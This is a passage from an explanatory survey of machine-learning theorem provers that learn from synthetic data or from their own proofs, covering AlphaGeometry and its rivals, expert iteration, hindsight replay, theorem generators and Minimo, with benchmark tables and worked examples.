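1. The program draws a random diagram. It picks constructions from a fixed list and adds one object at a time, so that the premises can't contradict each other. Suppose it draws a triangle ABC with AB = AC, then the midpoint D of BC, then a point E by reflecting A in C.
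2. The engine derives every fact it can. Triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, because AB = AC, BD = DC and they share AD. They are therefore congruent, so ∠ABC = ∠BCA. The engine also finds that AD is perpendicular to BC, and several facts about E.
3. The program picks one fact, here ∠ABC = ∠BCA, and traces it back to the premises behind it. The derivation used AB = AC and the midpoint D. It never used E, so E disappears.
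4. The program then separates the problem from the proof. The fact mentions only A, B and C, and nobody needs D to draw those three points. D therefore moves out of the premises and becomes the first step of the proof: "construct D, the midpoint of BC".

The result is a problem about an isosceles triangle and a proof that begins by adding a point, D. The program drew D before it had a problem to solve, so a choice that seems inspired required no insight. The program then left D out of the problem statement, and the model trains to add it back.

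Tracing back sometimes leaves auxiliary points the proof doesn't need. To find them, the program removes different sets of auxiliary points and reruns the engine on what remains. Which points are kept depends on the engine's rules. If the theorem about base angles were a built-in rule, the engine could complete the proof without D, and the model would learn nothing about midpoints from the example.

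Trinh and colleagues ran the pipeline on 100,000 processors for 72 hours and sampled nearly a billion sets of premises. This produced about 500 million proofs, or 100 million after removing duplicates. Only 9 million of the unique proofs contain an auxiliary construction. The longest proof has 247 steps, but only about one in 2,000 is longer than AlphaGeometry's average proof of an olympiad problem. Most of the theorems lack the symmetry that people like in a geometry problem.

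The synthetic data happens to contain nearly 20 of the 231 problems in a standard collection of textbook exercises and well-known theorems, but none of the 30 olympiad problems in the main test. The model therefore could not have memorised solutions to the olympiad problems, a possibility that is hard to rule out for a model trained on web text.

### How the model and the engine take turns

The language model is tiny by current standards, with 151 million parameters, slightly fewer than the smallest GPT-f, and a vocabulary of 757 tokens. It started from random weights and trained on all 100 million proofs, then on the 9 million that contain auxiliary constructions. Trinh and colleagues call the first stage "pretraining", although it involved no ordinary text.

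Given the isosceles triangle as a new problem, the system works as follows:

1. The engine derives everything it can from AB = AC. If it reaches the goal, the search is over.
2. Otherwise the model reads the problem and proposes a construction, such as the midpoint D of BC.
3. The engine adds D to the diagram and runs again, now with BD = DC to work with.
4. If the goal is still out of reach, the model proposes another point, taking the earlier ones into account.

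A hard problem may need several added points, and the first proposal is often useless. AlphaGeometry therefore uses beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most promising partial solutions after each round. In the main experiment it kept 512 of them, drew 32 proposals for each, and ran for up to 16 rounds. As with GPT-f, a bad proposal wastes time but cannot produce a false proof.

The main test set, IMO-AG-30, has 30 problems from IMO contests since 2000. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of them. The engine alone solved 14, so the model's suggestions added 11. When Trinh and colleagues had GPT-4 suggest the points instead, the engine solved 15. With human-written rules of thumb for adding points and a comparable amount of computing, it solved 18.

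The paper's ablations, experiments that remove one ingredient at a time, show how much of this survives with less training or less search:

| Change | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 25 |
| No first stage of training (only proofs with auxiliary points) | 21 |
| No second stage of training (all proofs, no extra focus on auxiliary points) | 23 |
| One fifth of the training data | 21 |
| 8 partial solutions kept instead of 512 | 21 |
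| 2 rounds of search instead of 16 | 21 |

Without the first stage, the system solves 21 problems instead of 25, even though most of the proofs in that stage contain no auxiliary points. These proofs may help because they are examples of what the engine can do by itself, and a good suggestion depends on that. With only 30 problems, though, a difference of two or even four could partly be luck. The table mostly shows that the system holds up well to large cuts in both training and search.

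### AlphaGeometry2

Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) describe the successor in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*. Its data still comes from random diagrams but is larger, with about 300 million theorems. The diagrams are up to twice as large, and the proofs have up to ten times as many steps. Half of the examples contain auxiliary points, up from 9%. The data also includes new kinds of theorem about moving objects, such as "when X moves along this line, Z stays on a fixed circle".

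A faster engine made much of this feasible. Chervonyi and colleagues timed both engines on 25 olympiad problems that need auxiliary points. The old engine took 1,180 seconds on average and the new one took 3.4.

They also changed how the program removes unnecessary points. The old method searched through subsets of the points, and 20 points have more than a million subsets. The new greedy method goes through the points once, starting with those that no other point depends on, and drops each point the engine doesn't need, so 20 points take 20 checks. It may miss the smallest possible set, but no point can be dropped from the set it finds.

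The new engine also accepts two names for the same point, which the first engine had no way to express. This allows a trick that geometers often use. Suppose lines a and b cross at X, and the goal is to show that X lies on a certain circle. Since that may be hard to prove directly, the model can instead propose a new point X′ where line a meets the circle. If the engine can prove that X′ also lies on b, then X′ and X are the same point, and X is on the circle.

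The model and the engine also exchange more information. The first model received only the problem and the points already added. The new models also receive the facts the engine has derived, those it could derive if the goal were true, and those that appear true from measuring the diagram. Several searches with different settings run in parallel and share the facts they prove about the original problem.

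Chervonyi and colleagues also enlarged the test set, taking all 45 geometry problems from the IMO contests of 2000 to 2024 and splitting some in two to make 50. AlphaGeometry2 solved 42, compared with 27 for the first AlphaGeometry and 16 for the new engine alone. They estimated that an average gold medallist would solve 40.9. Six of the eight unsolved problems can't be expressed in the system's language. AlphaGeometry2 also solved 20 of a harder set of 30 problems that experts had nominated for the IMO but that were never used there.

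AlphaGeometry2's score of 42 does not cleanly measure a formal-only prover, because the system combines models that started from random weights with others that started from versions of Google's Gemini already trained on mathematical text. The results table also has a row for "AG2 with AG1 setup", which solved 38. The journal version of the table defines this label as a single search tree, as in the first AlphaGeometry, and does not specify how the model was trained. Elsewhere the paper uses "AG1 setup" to mean training from scratch, so the 38 could be mistaken for the score of a model trained that way. The paper reports that a model trained from scratch did about as well as a pretrained one, so the text may not have mattered much.

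However it was trained, a model needs surprisingly little data to become useful. After only 250 training steps, or about 200 million tokens, one of the new models solved 27 of the 50 problems with a single search tree, as many as the first AlphaGeometry. The models still depend on sampling many suggestions. Without a search tree, they solved 2 of 26 problems that require auxiliary points when using only their top guess, and 9 when using 32 varied guesses.

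### What people still supplied

The training data contained no human-written problems, but people built everything that produced it, starting with the language. In an earlier version of their paper, Chervonyi and colleagues write the goal of the isosceles problem as `eqangle b a b c c b c a`, which means that the angle between BA and BC equals the angle between CB and CA. The language has words for equal lengths, parallel lines, points on a circle and little else. The first version of the language could express 66% of the IMO's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, and the second could express 88%. The second version still can't express inequalities or solid geometry.

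The vocabulary contains some abbreviated English, such as `coll` for collinear, but the wording hardly matters. Chervonyi and colleagues used a program to rewrite all the training data as English sentences ("Construct points d e f g such that...") and trained a new model on them. It solved as many problems as a model of the same size trained on the original data. Bordg (2026), in *The Topological Dual of a Dataset*, finds this unsurprising because both versions contain the same logical steps. The translated data also shows that text can be in English without containing any information about people.

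People also wrote the rules. The first engine has 75 of them, and many are theorems in their own right. Bordg describes these as hard-coded truths that the system never verifies. Unlike a prover built on Lean or Metamath, AlphaGeometry has no separate kernel to check its proofs. It relies on the engine itself, and Bordg points out that nobody has formally proved the engine sound.

At least one of AlphaGeometry's published proofs seems to be wrong. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), who built a competing system called HAGeo, report in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* that one step in the proof for Problem 1 of IMO 2020 assumes that three points lie on a line without proving it. They suspect a programming mistake and credit AlphaGeometry with 24 problems rather than 25. Such a mistake could affect more than this proof, because the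 engine that produced the step also generated AlphaGeometry's training data.

The list of constructions also contains human knowledge. Besides basic steps like drawing a point on a line, it has ready-made ones such as the centroid of a triangle, where the three medians meet. Trinh and colleagues think the ready-made constructions explain why random sampling rediscovered famous theorems. The sampler chose among the constructions with equal probability, but the centroid was on the list only because people had found it interesting.

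People also translated the test problems for AlphaGeometry, which can take some mathematical insight. Problem 6 of IMO 2008 starts with a quadrilateral and supposes that some circle touches all four of its extended sides. The translated version starts with the circle, draws four tangent lines, and gets the quadrilateral from where they cross. Chervonyi and colleagues tried using Gemini to translate problems, giving it several dozen manual translations as examples, and it translated 33 of 44. Gemini, a general model, is therefore part of a fully automatic version of the system, but translating test problems does not affect what the prover has learned.

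TongGeometry, another system for olympiad geometry, makes more use of human work than AlphaGeometry does. According to Chervonyi and colleagues, it relies on human expertise and existing problem diagrams to guide and filter its training data. Duan and colleagues put the result at over 100 million diagrams and 6 billion problems. TongGeometry is partly meant to invent problems that people will like, and human examples clearly help with this. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024), which introduced the system, reports that a qualifying contest for China's national team used one of its problems and that an American olympiad shortlisted two more. TongGeometry also solved all 30 problems in IMO-AG-30, but because people's taste in problems shaped its data, this score is weaker evidence of what a machine can learn without human guidance.

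### How much does the learned model contribute?

AlphaGeometry's increase from 14 solved problems to 25 may be strong evidence that a model can learn something valuable from random diagrams, depending on how many problems the engine could solve with help from a method that doesn't learn.

One such method is algebraic and dates from the 1970s. Wu's method replaces points with coordinates and turns the whole problem into polynomial equations. For the isosceles triangle, put B at (0, 0), C at (2, 0) and A at (x, y). The premise AB = AC becomes

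x² + y² − (x − 2)² − y² = 0, which simplifies to 4(x − 1) = 0.

The slopes of the two sides give the tangents of the base angles, y/x at B and y/(2 − x) at C. These are equal when

y(2 − x) − yx = 0, which simplifies to −2y(x − 1) = 0.

The second expression is the first multiplied by −y/2, so whenever the premise holds, the conclusion does too. The method required neither a midpoint nor ingenuity. In principle it can settle every problem in IMO-AG-30, but the polynomials can become enormous, and the proof is a calculation that few people would want to read.

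Trinh and colleagues ran an existing implementation of Wu's method for up to 48 hours per problem and solved 10. Duan and colleagues report that Sinha and colleagues later solved 15 with the method and found that it complements AlphaGeometry well, with the two together solving 27. AlphaGeometry's engine solves 14 problems alone and 21 when combined with Wu's method, in both cases without a learned model. Measured against 21 rather than 14, the learned model's contribution is considerably smaller.

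HAGeo is a more direct challenge because it uses the same kind of engine and changes only where the points come from. It has no neural network. It measures the diagram numerically to find points with special properties, such as a point where three lines happen to meet or a midpoint that lies on a circle. It picks up to six points at random from these candidates, along with some arbitrary constructions, and runs the engine. If that fails, it tries another selection, up to 4,096 times. HAGeo solved 28 of the 30 problems.

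Duan and colleagues also tried adding points purely at random, and this solved 25. AlphaGeometry's official score is the same.

The table combines the scores that Trinh, Chervonyi, Duan and their colleagues report, including some from other teams.

| System | What suggests the points | Solved of 30 | Solved of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine | nothing | 14 | 14 |
| AlphaGeometry2's engine | nothing | 15 | 16 |
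| HAGeo's engine | nothing | 15 | – |
| AlphaGeometry's engine and older rules of thumb | human-written rules | 18 | – |
| AlphaGeometry's engine and Wu's method | nothing | 21 | – |
| HAGeo's engine and random points | chance | 25 | – |
| AlphaGeometry | model trained on generated proofs | 25 (or 24) | 27 |
| AlphaGeometry and Wu's method | model trained on generated proofs | 27 | – |
| HAGeo | human-written rules and chance | 28 | – |
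| AlphaGeometry2, one search tree | one model, training not specified | 28 | 38 |
| AlphaGeometry2, full system | several models, some pretrained on text | 30 | 42 |
| TongGeometry | models trained with guidance from human problems | 30 | – |

Since IMO-AG-30 is small and fairly easy, Duan and colleagues also assembled 409 olympiad problems with difficulty ratings from users of a mathematics app. AlphaGeometry solved 177 of these. The random-point method solved 204 with 2,048 attempts per problem, and HAGeo solved 263. With 8,192 attempts, HAGeo solved 287, including 2 of the 22 hardest problems, of which AlphaGeometry and the random-point method solved none.

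These comparisons aren't quite fair to AlphaGeometry. To fit the 409 problems onto one 64-core machine, Duan and colleagues had it keep 16 partial solutions instead of 512. HAGeo's engine was also over 20 times as fast as AlphaGeometry's in their test. Without added points, the two engines solve about the same number of problems (15 against 14), but HAGeo's accepts two names for the same point, which could matter a lot when random constructions land on existing points. Running AlphaGeometry's model and random points on the same engine, with the same number of attempts, would show how much the model adds.

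Even so, the result for random points suggests that much of AlphaGeometry's success came from a fast engine and many attempts. Random points may do so well partly because a typical problem has many helpful points. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) reports that its language model often suggests different constructions from AlphaGeometry's for the same problem, and sometimes needs fewer.

The evidence that learning helps is stronger for AlphaGeometry2. Adding one model raised the number of problems its engine solved from 16 to 38 of the 50. Solving 9 of 26 hard problems with just 32 guesses also looks much more efficient than chance, since HAGeo's random baseline had thousands. Some of AlphaGeometry2's constructions seem unlikely to be found by luck. For Problem 4 of IMO 2024, it added a single point E on a particular line so that ∠AEB is a right angle. This created the similar triangles the proof needed,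 and the system finished within 30 seconds. But HAGeo solved the 2024 and 2025 IMO geometry problems in under 20 seconds each, so an elegant solution doesn't prove that a problem needed a learned model.

By 2026, general models could solve at least one olympiad geometry problem without a special engine. *MechGeo* (2026) describes a system in which Claude Opus 4.8 restated Problem 2 of IMO 2026 in a simple intermediate language and a fixed program converted the result to Lean. GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote a 569-line proof in about 82 minutes. This was far slower than AlphaGeometry2's 30 seconds, but Lean's kernel checked the proof, so nobody has to trust hand-coded geometry rules.

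AlphaGeometry's method is also hard to apply to other subjects. Trinh and colleagues list four things it requires: a formal version of the subject's objects, a way to sample random premises, a symbolic engine, and a procedure for tracing facts back to their premises. Plane geometry is unusual in having an engine that can derive nearly everything of interest about a diagram in seconds. They say that even the formal definitions for combinatorics are at an early stage. Experts in a new subject would have to build a strong engine for it, so the method would still depend on human knowledge, which would go into the engine's rules instead of the training data.

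## Can a prover start from axioms and learn from its own proofs?

A prover without an engine like AlphaGeometry's can still learn from its own successful searches, through expert iteration. Wu, Jiang and colleagues started this loop with a model that had already trained on human text. With random weights, it looks like this:

1. Take a list of statements, an untrained model and an empty collection of proofs.
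2. Search for a proof of each statement. The model decides which steps to try, and each search has a time limit.
3. Add every proof that the kernel accepts to the collection.
4. Adjust the model's weights to increase the sum of log p(t | g), where g is a goal in one of the collected proofs and t is the step that the proof takes there.
5. Return to step 2 with the improved model.

The loop doesn't require any human proofs, but it has trouble getting started. Suppose a theorem has one short proof of ten steps, and the model has 20 options at each step. If it picks at random, it finds the proof with probability

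(1/20)^10, or about 1 in 10 trillion.

The prover's first pass produces almost no proofs, and those are very short. The loop of learning from its own proofs can also stall later, when every remaining statement is much harder than the ones it has proved. A failed proof search normally gives the model nothing to imitate. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero don't have this problem. Even when two terrible players play Go, one of them wins, so each game contains some information about which moves are better.

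### Human statements without human proofs

In *Learning to Reason in Large Theories without Imitation* (2019), Bansal, Szegedy and colleagues trained a prover for HOL Light, a proof assistant with a large library of topology, calculus and measure theory. They gave their model 10,214 theorem statements to practise on, without the proofs, and kept another 3,225 for validation. Each proof step consists of a tactic and a list of premises, which are earlier theorems for the tactic to use. There are only a few tactics but around 10,000 possible premises at a typical step, so an untrained model hardly ever picks the right ones. The plain loop of searching for proofs and training on those found soon stalled, and the model proved 7.0% of the validation theorems.

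The remedy was to add some premises that look relevant by a simple rule from search engines. The rule compares the symbols in the goal with those in each earlier theorem, and gives rare symbols more weight. A symbol that occurs in n of the library's N theorems has the weight

log(N / n).

In a library of 16,000 theorems, a symbol found in half of them has a weight of 0.7, while one found in only 16 has a weight of 6.9. When a goal is about orthogonal matrices, the system therefore suggests other theorems about them. During training, it interleaves these suggestions with the model's own.

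Most of the added premises are useless, but they usually do little harm. When Bansal and colleagues added four random premises to steps that used MESON, one of the main tactics, 97% of the steps still worked, but only 53% did with 16 extra premises. After a successful proof, the system removes the premises one at a time and reruns the step to find which ones the proof needed. It then trains the model to select those and rank the discarded ones lower.

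With this change, the loop proved 56.3% of the validation theorems. A model with the same architecture that only imitated human proofs proved 49.95%, and one that combined human proofs with the loop proved 59.9%. Adding human proofs to the loop therefore raised the result by less than four percentage points. The full method proved 64% of the theorems at some point during training, compared with 43% when the simple rule chose all the premises and the model learned only to choose tactics. One run took over 25 years of processor time.

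People still supplied the statements, the tactics and the library of premises, and they arranged the library so that each theorem comes after the ones it is likely to need. Bansal and colleagues also used human proofs to choose among three versions of the matching rule. That choice passes on very little information from the proofs, but anyone claiming strictly "no human proofs" would have to mention it.

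*TacticZero* (Wu, Walder and colleagues, 2021) also trained on human statements alone, in the related proof assistant HOL4. It used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more of a numerical reward. A proof earns 5 points, or 15 if the model has had below-average success with that theorem, and a failed attempt loses 5. The model also earns small rewards during an attempt, such as 0.2 points for proving a subgoal, so a failed attempt still gives some information about which steps helped. The model also learns when to abandon a line of attack and return to an earlier one.

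TacticZero proved 132 of 268 test theorems with ten seconds for each. Three conventional provers, E, Vampire and Z3, proved 112 between them. But the test set contained only theorems already known to be provable with TacticZero's small set of tactics. The training set had the same restriction, which makes it easier to start learning. The part of the model that turns formulas into lists of numbers had also trained on 4,360 definitions and theorems from the HOL4 library. TacticZero learned without human proofs, but people had chosen its problems and the formulas from which it learned to represent them.

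### What a failed search did prove

A prover that fails to reach its target still proves other things along the way. In robotics and games, hindsight experience replay makes use of failed attempts by treating whatever state the system reached as if it had been the goal. In *Proving Theorems using Incremental Learning and Hindsight Experience Replay* (2021), Aygün, Orseau and colleagues adapted this method to first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists".

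To prove a target statement, the prover adds its negation to the axioms, then combines clauses (statements of the form "this or that or that") until it derives a contradiction. A network estimates how likely each new clause is to be part of the proof, and the prover tries promising clauses early. Suppose the axioms are that a parent's parent is a grandparent, that Alice is Bob's parent and that Bob is Charlie's. The target is that Alice is Dave's grandparent. The prover can't prove this, but it derives that Alice is Charlie's grandparent. If that becomes the target instead, the rule and the two parent facts are examples of useful clauses, and all other clauses in the search are examples of useless ones.

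A search that generates n clauses yields around n² training pairs, each consisting of a new target and a clause that helped to reach it. The prover would otherwise have almost no training data, but there are far too many of these pairs to use, so it trains on a sample weighted towards short targets.

Aygün and colleagues tested this on 1,116 problems in 20 domains from TPTP, a standard library of problems for automated provers. They trained a separate set of networks for each domain from random weights, using statements written by humans but no human proofs. The table shows the totals and the results for three of the domains.

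| Domain | Problems | No learning | Learning from proofs only | Learning with hindsight | E, one hour | E, seven days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 1,116 | 490 | 753 | 949 | 935 | 972 |
| GEO6 (geometry) | 164 | 86 | 164 | 164 | 164 | 164 |
| FLD2 (field theory) | 143 | 6 | 8 | 86 | 87 | 97 |
| MED1 (medicine) | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

In geometry, the basic search solved about half of the problems, and ordinary expert iteration solved the rest. In field theory, the basic search solved 6 problems, and learning from those 6 proofs led to only 2 more. Hindsight mattered in domains like field theory, where expert iteration would otherwise have had almost nothing to learn from.

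Matching E is impressive because experts had been improving E for almost two decades. The learned prover also found a shorter proof for 98% of the problems that both solved, although E generates clauses about 26 times as fast. However, the learned prover practised on the same problems it was scored on. Nobody gave it the proofs, but its score doesn't measure how well the networks would do on new problems. Training used 1,000 search processes for a week in each domain, or about 125 days of processing per problem.

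A program replaces each symbol's name with a fixed list of random numbers before the networks process it, so "parent" has no connection to the English word. A prover can evidently do well on these problems without names, although this isn't a direct comparison that would show how much names help. Even without names, TPTP still contains some information about the world, because it has a medicine category, which poses the same problem as the voting theorems in the Archive of Formal Proofs.

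### Making theorems instead of waiting for them

A generator can also supply true statements by working forwards from known facts. Unlike a prover, which must reach a given theorem, it can stop after any step and use the statement it has derived as the theorem.

Wang and Deng (2020), in *Learning to Prove Theorems by Learning to Generate Theorems*, built MetaGen, which generates theorems and their proofs in Metamath. It picks a known theorem, substitutes expressions for its variables, and joins the result to existing proofs. Suppose one step shows that x² = 1 and x > 0 imply x = 1, and another proof shows that x³ > 0 implies x > 0. Joining them gives both a new theorem, that x² = 1 and x³ > 0 imply x = 1, and its proof.

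Careless substitution produces theorems that are true only because a hypothesis is false, such as "if 1 = 2, then x = 7". MetaGen avoids these by allowing a hypothesis only if the same expression occurs in an existing theorem or proof. It can choose its steps at random or learn to choose them. It learns by imitation if human proofs are available, and it can learn by reinforcement if there are only human-written statements, with a reward for generated theorems that a second network classifies as human-written.

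Wang and Deng then trained an existing prover, Holophrasm, on human proofs, generated proofs or both. It attempted 2,720 test theorems from set.mm.

| Human proofs used | No generated proofs | Randomly generated proofs added | Proofs from a learned generator added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 219 | 346 | 357 |
| 2,179 | 454 | 457 | 472 |
| 21,786 | 557 | 565 | 600 |

The top row is less impressive than it looks, because a version of the prover with no training proofs solved 312 theorems using simple symbol matching and a language model of theorem statements. Adding 300,000 generated proofs raised that total by at most 45, far less than about 2,000 human proofs did. When there were no human proofs, training the generator to resemble human mathematics gained only 11 theorems over random generation, perhaps because even the random generator starts from human theorems. MetaGen needs human theorem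 statements in every row of the table, so even the prover in the top row did not start from axioms alone.

Firoiu, Aygün and colleagues (2021), in *Training a First-Order Theorem Prover from Synthetic Data*, did begin from axioms. Their generator takes the axioms of one TPTP domain, combines two clauses, combines the result with another clause, and so on for between 5 and 15 steps. The last clause is the theorem. An earlier version, in *Learning to Prove from Synthetic Theorems* (2020), chose each step uniformly at random, but this tends to produce enormous clauses. The later version favours short ones. With the usual formula for such choices, the probability of picking a clause c is proportional to

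exp(−size(c) / T)

where size(c) is the number of symbols and T sets how strong the preference is. At T = 10, a clause of 5 symbols is about seven times as likely as one of 25.

The prover isn't given the generator's derivation of a theorem. It has to find its own proof, and it trains only on the proofs it finds. Because the generator can produce an unlimited number of theorems, some of them easy, the prover can find proofs to learn from at the beginning. Firoiu and colleagues chose the number of steps and the value of T so that the theorems would be hard for the E prover without being too long or too repetitive.

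The basic prover solved 42% of 606 human-written TPTP problems, and the best trained one solved 72%. Neither the generator nor the prover had seen any of these problems before the test, which is clear evidence that practice on machine-made theorems can carry over to theorems people care about. But the trained prover solved nearly all of the generated problems in most domains, which left it little more to learn from them. The generator also can't produce theorems that introduce new hypotheses or symbols. In principle, it could have produced 78% of the test problems, but only 4 of the 30 in number theory.

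### Minimo

A better generator would make harder theorems as the prover improves. Minimo does this with a single model that invents conjectures and tries to prove them. In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) gave the model the axioms of a subject but no theorems or proofs. It is a small language model with about 8.5 million parameters that starts from random weights and reads and writes text one character at a time.

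An untrained language model produces gibberish, so Minimo restricts what its model can write. Minimo works in Peano, a small proof environment where every expression has a type, such as "number" or "proposition". Before the model picks each symbol, a program works out which symbols could still lead to a complete proposition, and the model must choose from those. After "2 + 1 =", for example, only an expression for a number can follow. The result is always well formed, though not necessarily true, unless it runs past a limit of 150 tokens, which happens less than 10% of the time.

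Minimo then searches for a proof with Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaZero uses. The search builds a tree of possible steps, mostly exploring promising branches but occasionally trying less explored ones. Peano lists the legal steps, and the model assigns them probabilities and estimates how likely each position is to lead to a proof.

Minimo scores a theorem's difficulty by adding up the log probabilities that the current model assigns to the steps of its proof, much as GPT-f does when it chooses its next goal. A lower score means a harder theorem, and Poesia and colleagues confirmed that proofs with lower scores usually take longer to find. Minimo labels the lowest-scoring 10% of theorems "hard", the highest-scoring 50% "trivial", and the rest "easy". It trains the model to write a statement that fits a given label, then prompts it for hard ones in the next round.

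Most early conjectures are false or too difficult to prove, so Minimo also uses hindsight. It looks through a failed search for other facts proved along the way, removes unneeded steps from their proofs, and discards any fact it has seen before. One search can produce hundreds of new theorems this way. They serve as examples for the prover and as examples of true statements for the conjecturing side of the model.

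### One round of arithmetic

Minimo's arithmetic defines numbers by starting at 0 and repeatedly taking the successor, s. So 1 is s(0), 2 is s(1) and 3 is s(2). Two of the axioms describe addition:

- n + 0 = n
- n + s(m) = s(n + m)

Poesia and colleagues mention that Minimo often conjectures statements like 2 + 1 = 0 and ends up proving 2 + 1 = 3. The round could go as follows, with made-up probabilities.

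1. The model writes the conjecture 2 + 1 = 0. This is a proper equation between numbers, so the program allows it.
2. The search applies the second axiom and gets 2 + 1 = s(2 + 0). It applies the first axiom and gets 2 + 0 = 2. Substituting one into the other gives 2 + 1 = s(2), which is 2 + 1 = 3. It also derives some irrelevant facts, such as 0 + 0 = 0. It never reaches 2 + 1 = 0, and after 1,000 expansions it gives up.
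3. Hindsight replaces the target with 2 + 1 = 3 and keeps the three steps that led there.
4. Suppose the model gave those steps probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05. Their product is 0.001, so the score is log 0.001 = −6.9. A one-step proof of 0 + 0 = 0 with probability 0.1 would score −2.3. If −6.9 is among the lowest tenth of scores, 2 + 1 = 3 counts as hard.
5. The model trains on the three steps, on the positions where they occurred, and on 2 + 1 = 3 as an example of a hard theorem.

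After training, the model might give each of the same steps a probability of 0.5. The score rises to log 0.125 = −2.1, and 2 + 1 = 3 is no longer hard. When asked for a hard theorem, the model should now produce something else, perhaps 2 + 2 = 4, so the theorems get harder as the model improves.

Minimo can't disprove 2 + 1 = 0 because its axioms don't state that 0 is not the successor of any number. The axioms therefore also hold on a clock with three hours, where 2 + 1 is 0. Minimo runs out of time on this false conjecture, as it would on a true but very hard one.

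### What Minimo learned

Poesia and colleagues tried Minimo on propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if"), arithmetic and group theory. A group is a collection of objects with an operation like addition, and in the version used here, the order in which objects are combined doesn't matter. Each run had five rounds of 200 conjectures and took at most 16 hours on one graphics processor.

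The conjectures it proved directly, without hindsight, needed longer proofs as training went on:

| Subject | Average steps, early | Average steps, late | Longest proof, early | Longest proof, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group theory | 2.67 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Propositional logic | 2.75 | 4.21 | 5 | 11 |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 | 3.35 | 4 | 7 |

The prover also improved. Later versions of the model usually gave higher probabilities to the proofs of new conjectures than earlier versions did, though the gains shrank towards the end. Hindsight was essential, because without it the model drifted towards easy conjectures in all three subjects. In arithmetic, it often produced new but trivial conjectures by adding pointless assumptions to 0 = 0.

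Some of this skill carried over to human-written problems. Poesia and colleagues tested Minimo on basic theorems from Stephen Kleene's 1952 logic textbook (35 by the paper's count, though its appendix prints 30) and on ten levels of the Natural Number Game. Its success rate on both rose over the five rounds. Only the final arithmetic model could prove that s(n) + m = s(n + m), which requires induction on the right variable. Its proof took 12 steps in the main case, compared with 7 in Poesia and colleagues' version.

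These are small results. One of the ten arithmetic problems is x·y + z = x·y + z, and most of the others are the first facts anyone would prove about addition and multiplication. But Minimo used less human input than any of the provers that practised on statements written by people. People supplied the axioms, advice on whether to apply each rule forwards or backwards, and a few English labels such as "nat" and "STATE". They didn't choose any of the theorems it learned from. As a result, Minimo couldn't learn which theorems people find interesting, which makes it hard for it to find such theorems itself.

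### Hard is not the same as useful

In group theory, the conjecture with the longest proof in the last round was this one, where e is the identity, the element that changes nothing:

if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))).

Both sides simplify to e. The proof is nine steps long because removing the many copies of e takes that many, and the theorem would not interest mathematicians.

Minimo's measure of difficulty encourages padded statements, because padding is an easy way to lower the score, and a lower score counts as harder. The score is the sum of the log-probabilities the model gives to the proof steps, so a long series of routine steps can look harder than one good idea. Nine steps with probability 0.5 each score −6.2, while a single unexpected step with probability 0.01 scores −4.6.

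A better measure of difficulty would not solve the problem on its own. Firoiu and colleagues point out that mathematics is full of problems that are short, hard and different from one another but still dull, such as factoring arbitrary large numbers. Their preference for short theorems removes padding, but it doesn't separate deep theorems from tedious calculations.

A generator could imitate human taste, as MetaGen does when it is rewarded for theorems that look human. But for a formal-only prover, this would bring human theorem statements back into training, along with any information they carry about the people who chose them. Firoiu and colleagues also mention an older proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber to define interestingness through compression, roughly the discovery of patterns that allow a shorter description of what one already knows.

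They think the most promising measure is usefulness. A theorem, once proved, can serve as a lemma in other proofs, so a program can observe which theorems help. A simple version would count the steps a lemma saves:

usefulness = steps saved in other proofs − steps needed to prove the lemma.

If a lemma takes 12 steps to prove and shortens each of ten other proofs by 11 steps, it saves 110 − 12 = 98 steps. The equation about e and g would probably save none. This calculation needs no human judgment, but the result depends on which other proofs are in the collection. If a prover mostly proves padded equations, the most useful lemmas will be those that remove padding. A prover can use this measure to organise a body of mathematics, but the measure may not be enough to get a worthwhile one started.

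Minimo begins every proof from the axioms and never adds its theorems to a library, so it can't reuse them as lemmas. Poesia and colleagues consider this one of its two main limitations, since proofs without lemmas can be exponentially longer. The other is that a large library would create too many possible steps. Minimo would then need to learn which premises are relevant, as Bansal and colleagues' prover did, but without a human library to train on.

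*Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (2026) takes up the missing library. It works in a Hilbert system, a version of propositional logic with a few axioms and almost no rules, where even obvious facts are laborious to prove. A typical system of this kind has the axioms

- A → (B → A)
- (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))

and a single rule, which allows one to conclude Y from X and X → Y. Proving that A implies A takes five lines:

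1. A → ((A → A) → A), from the first axiom
2. (A → ((A → A) → A)) → ((A → (A → A)) → (A → A)), from the second axiom
3. (A → (A → A)) → (A → A), from lines 1 and 2
4. A → (A → A), from the first axiom
5. A → A, from lines 3 and 4

Once A → A is in the library, later proofs can use it in one line. The learning algorithm treats theorems it reaches during a search as future goals and saves the useful ones as lemmas. Over several generations, it found many theorems and could prove what the paper calls "a meaningful fraction" of a set of human-written problems. Including its lemmas in the prompt also helped a general language model prove more theorems, which suggests they are useful outside the system that found them.

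The method relies on the system's basic rules rather than a human theorem library, so it is close in spirit to Minimo, but this doesn't on its own establish that the learned parts began from random weights. *DreamProver* (2026) also builds a library of lemmas, but it does so by prompting a general-purpose large language model to prove theorems from a training set. When a theorem is too hard, the system breaks it into intermediate theorems that the model can prove, then uses these to form new lemmas. The library may grow from simple lemmas to advanced ones, but the model that proposes the proofs has learned from human text.

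Propositional logic is also an unusually easy place to start, because a computer can decide whether any formula is a theorem by checking every combination of true and false values for its variables. No such test exists for first-order logic or set theory, and *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* leaves open whether its approach would work there.

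## How much proving ability does ordinary text add?

The score of a prover trained without text doesn't show how much text would have helped. To find out, researchers can train two copies of one prover on the same formal proofs and test them with the same search. One copy starts from random weights ("from scratch"), and the other starts from a model already trained on text.

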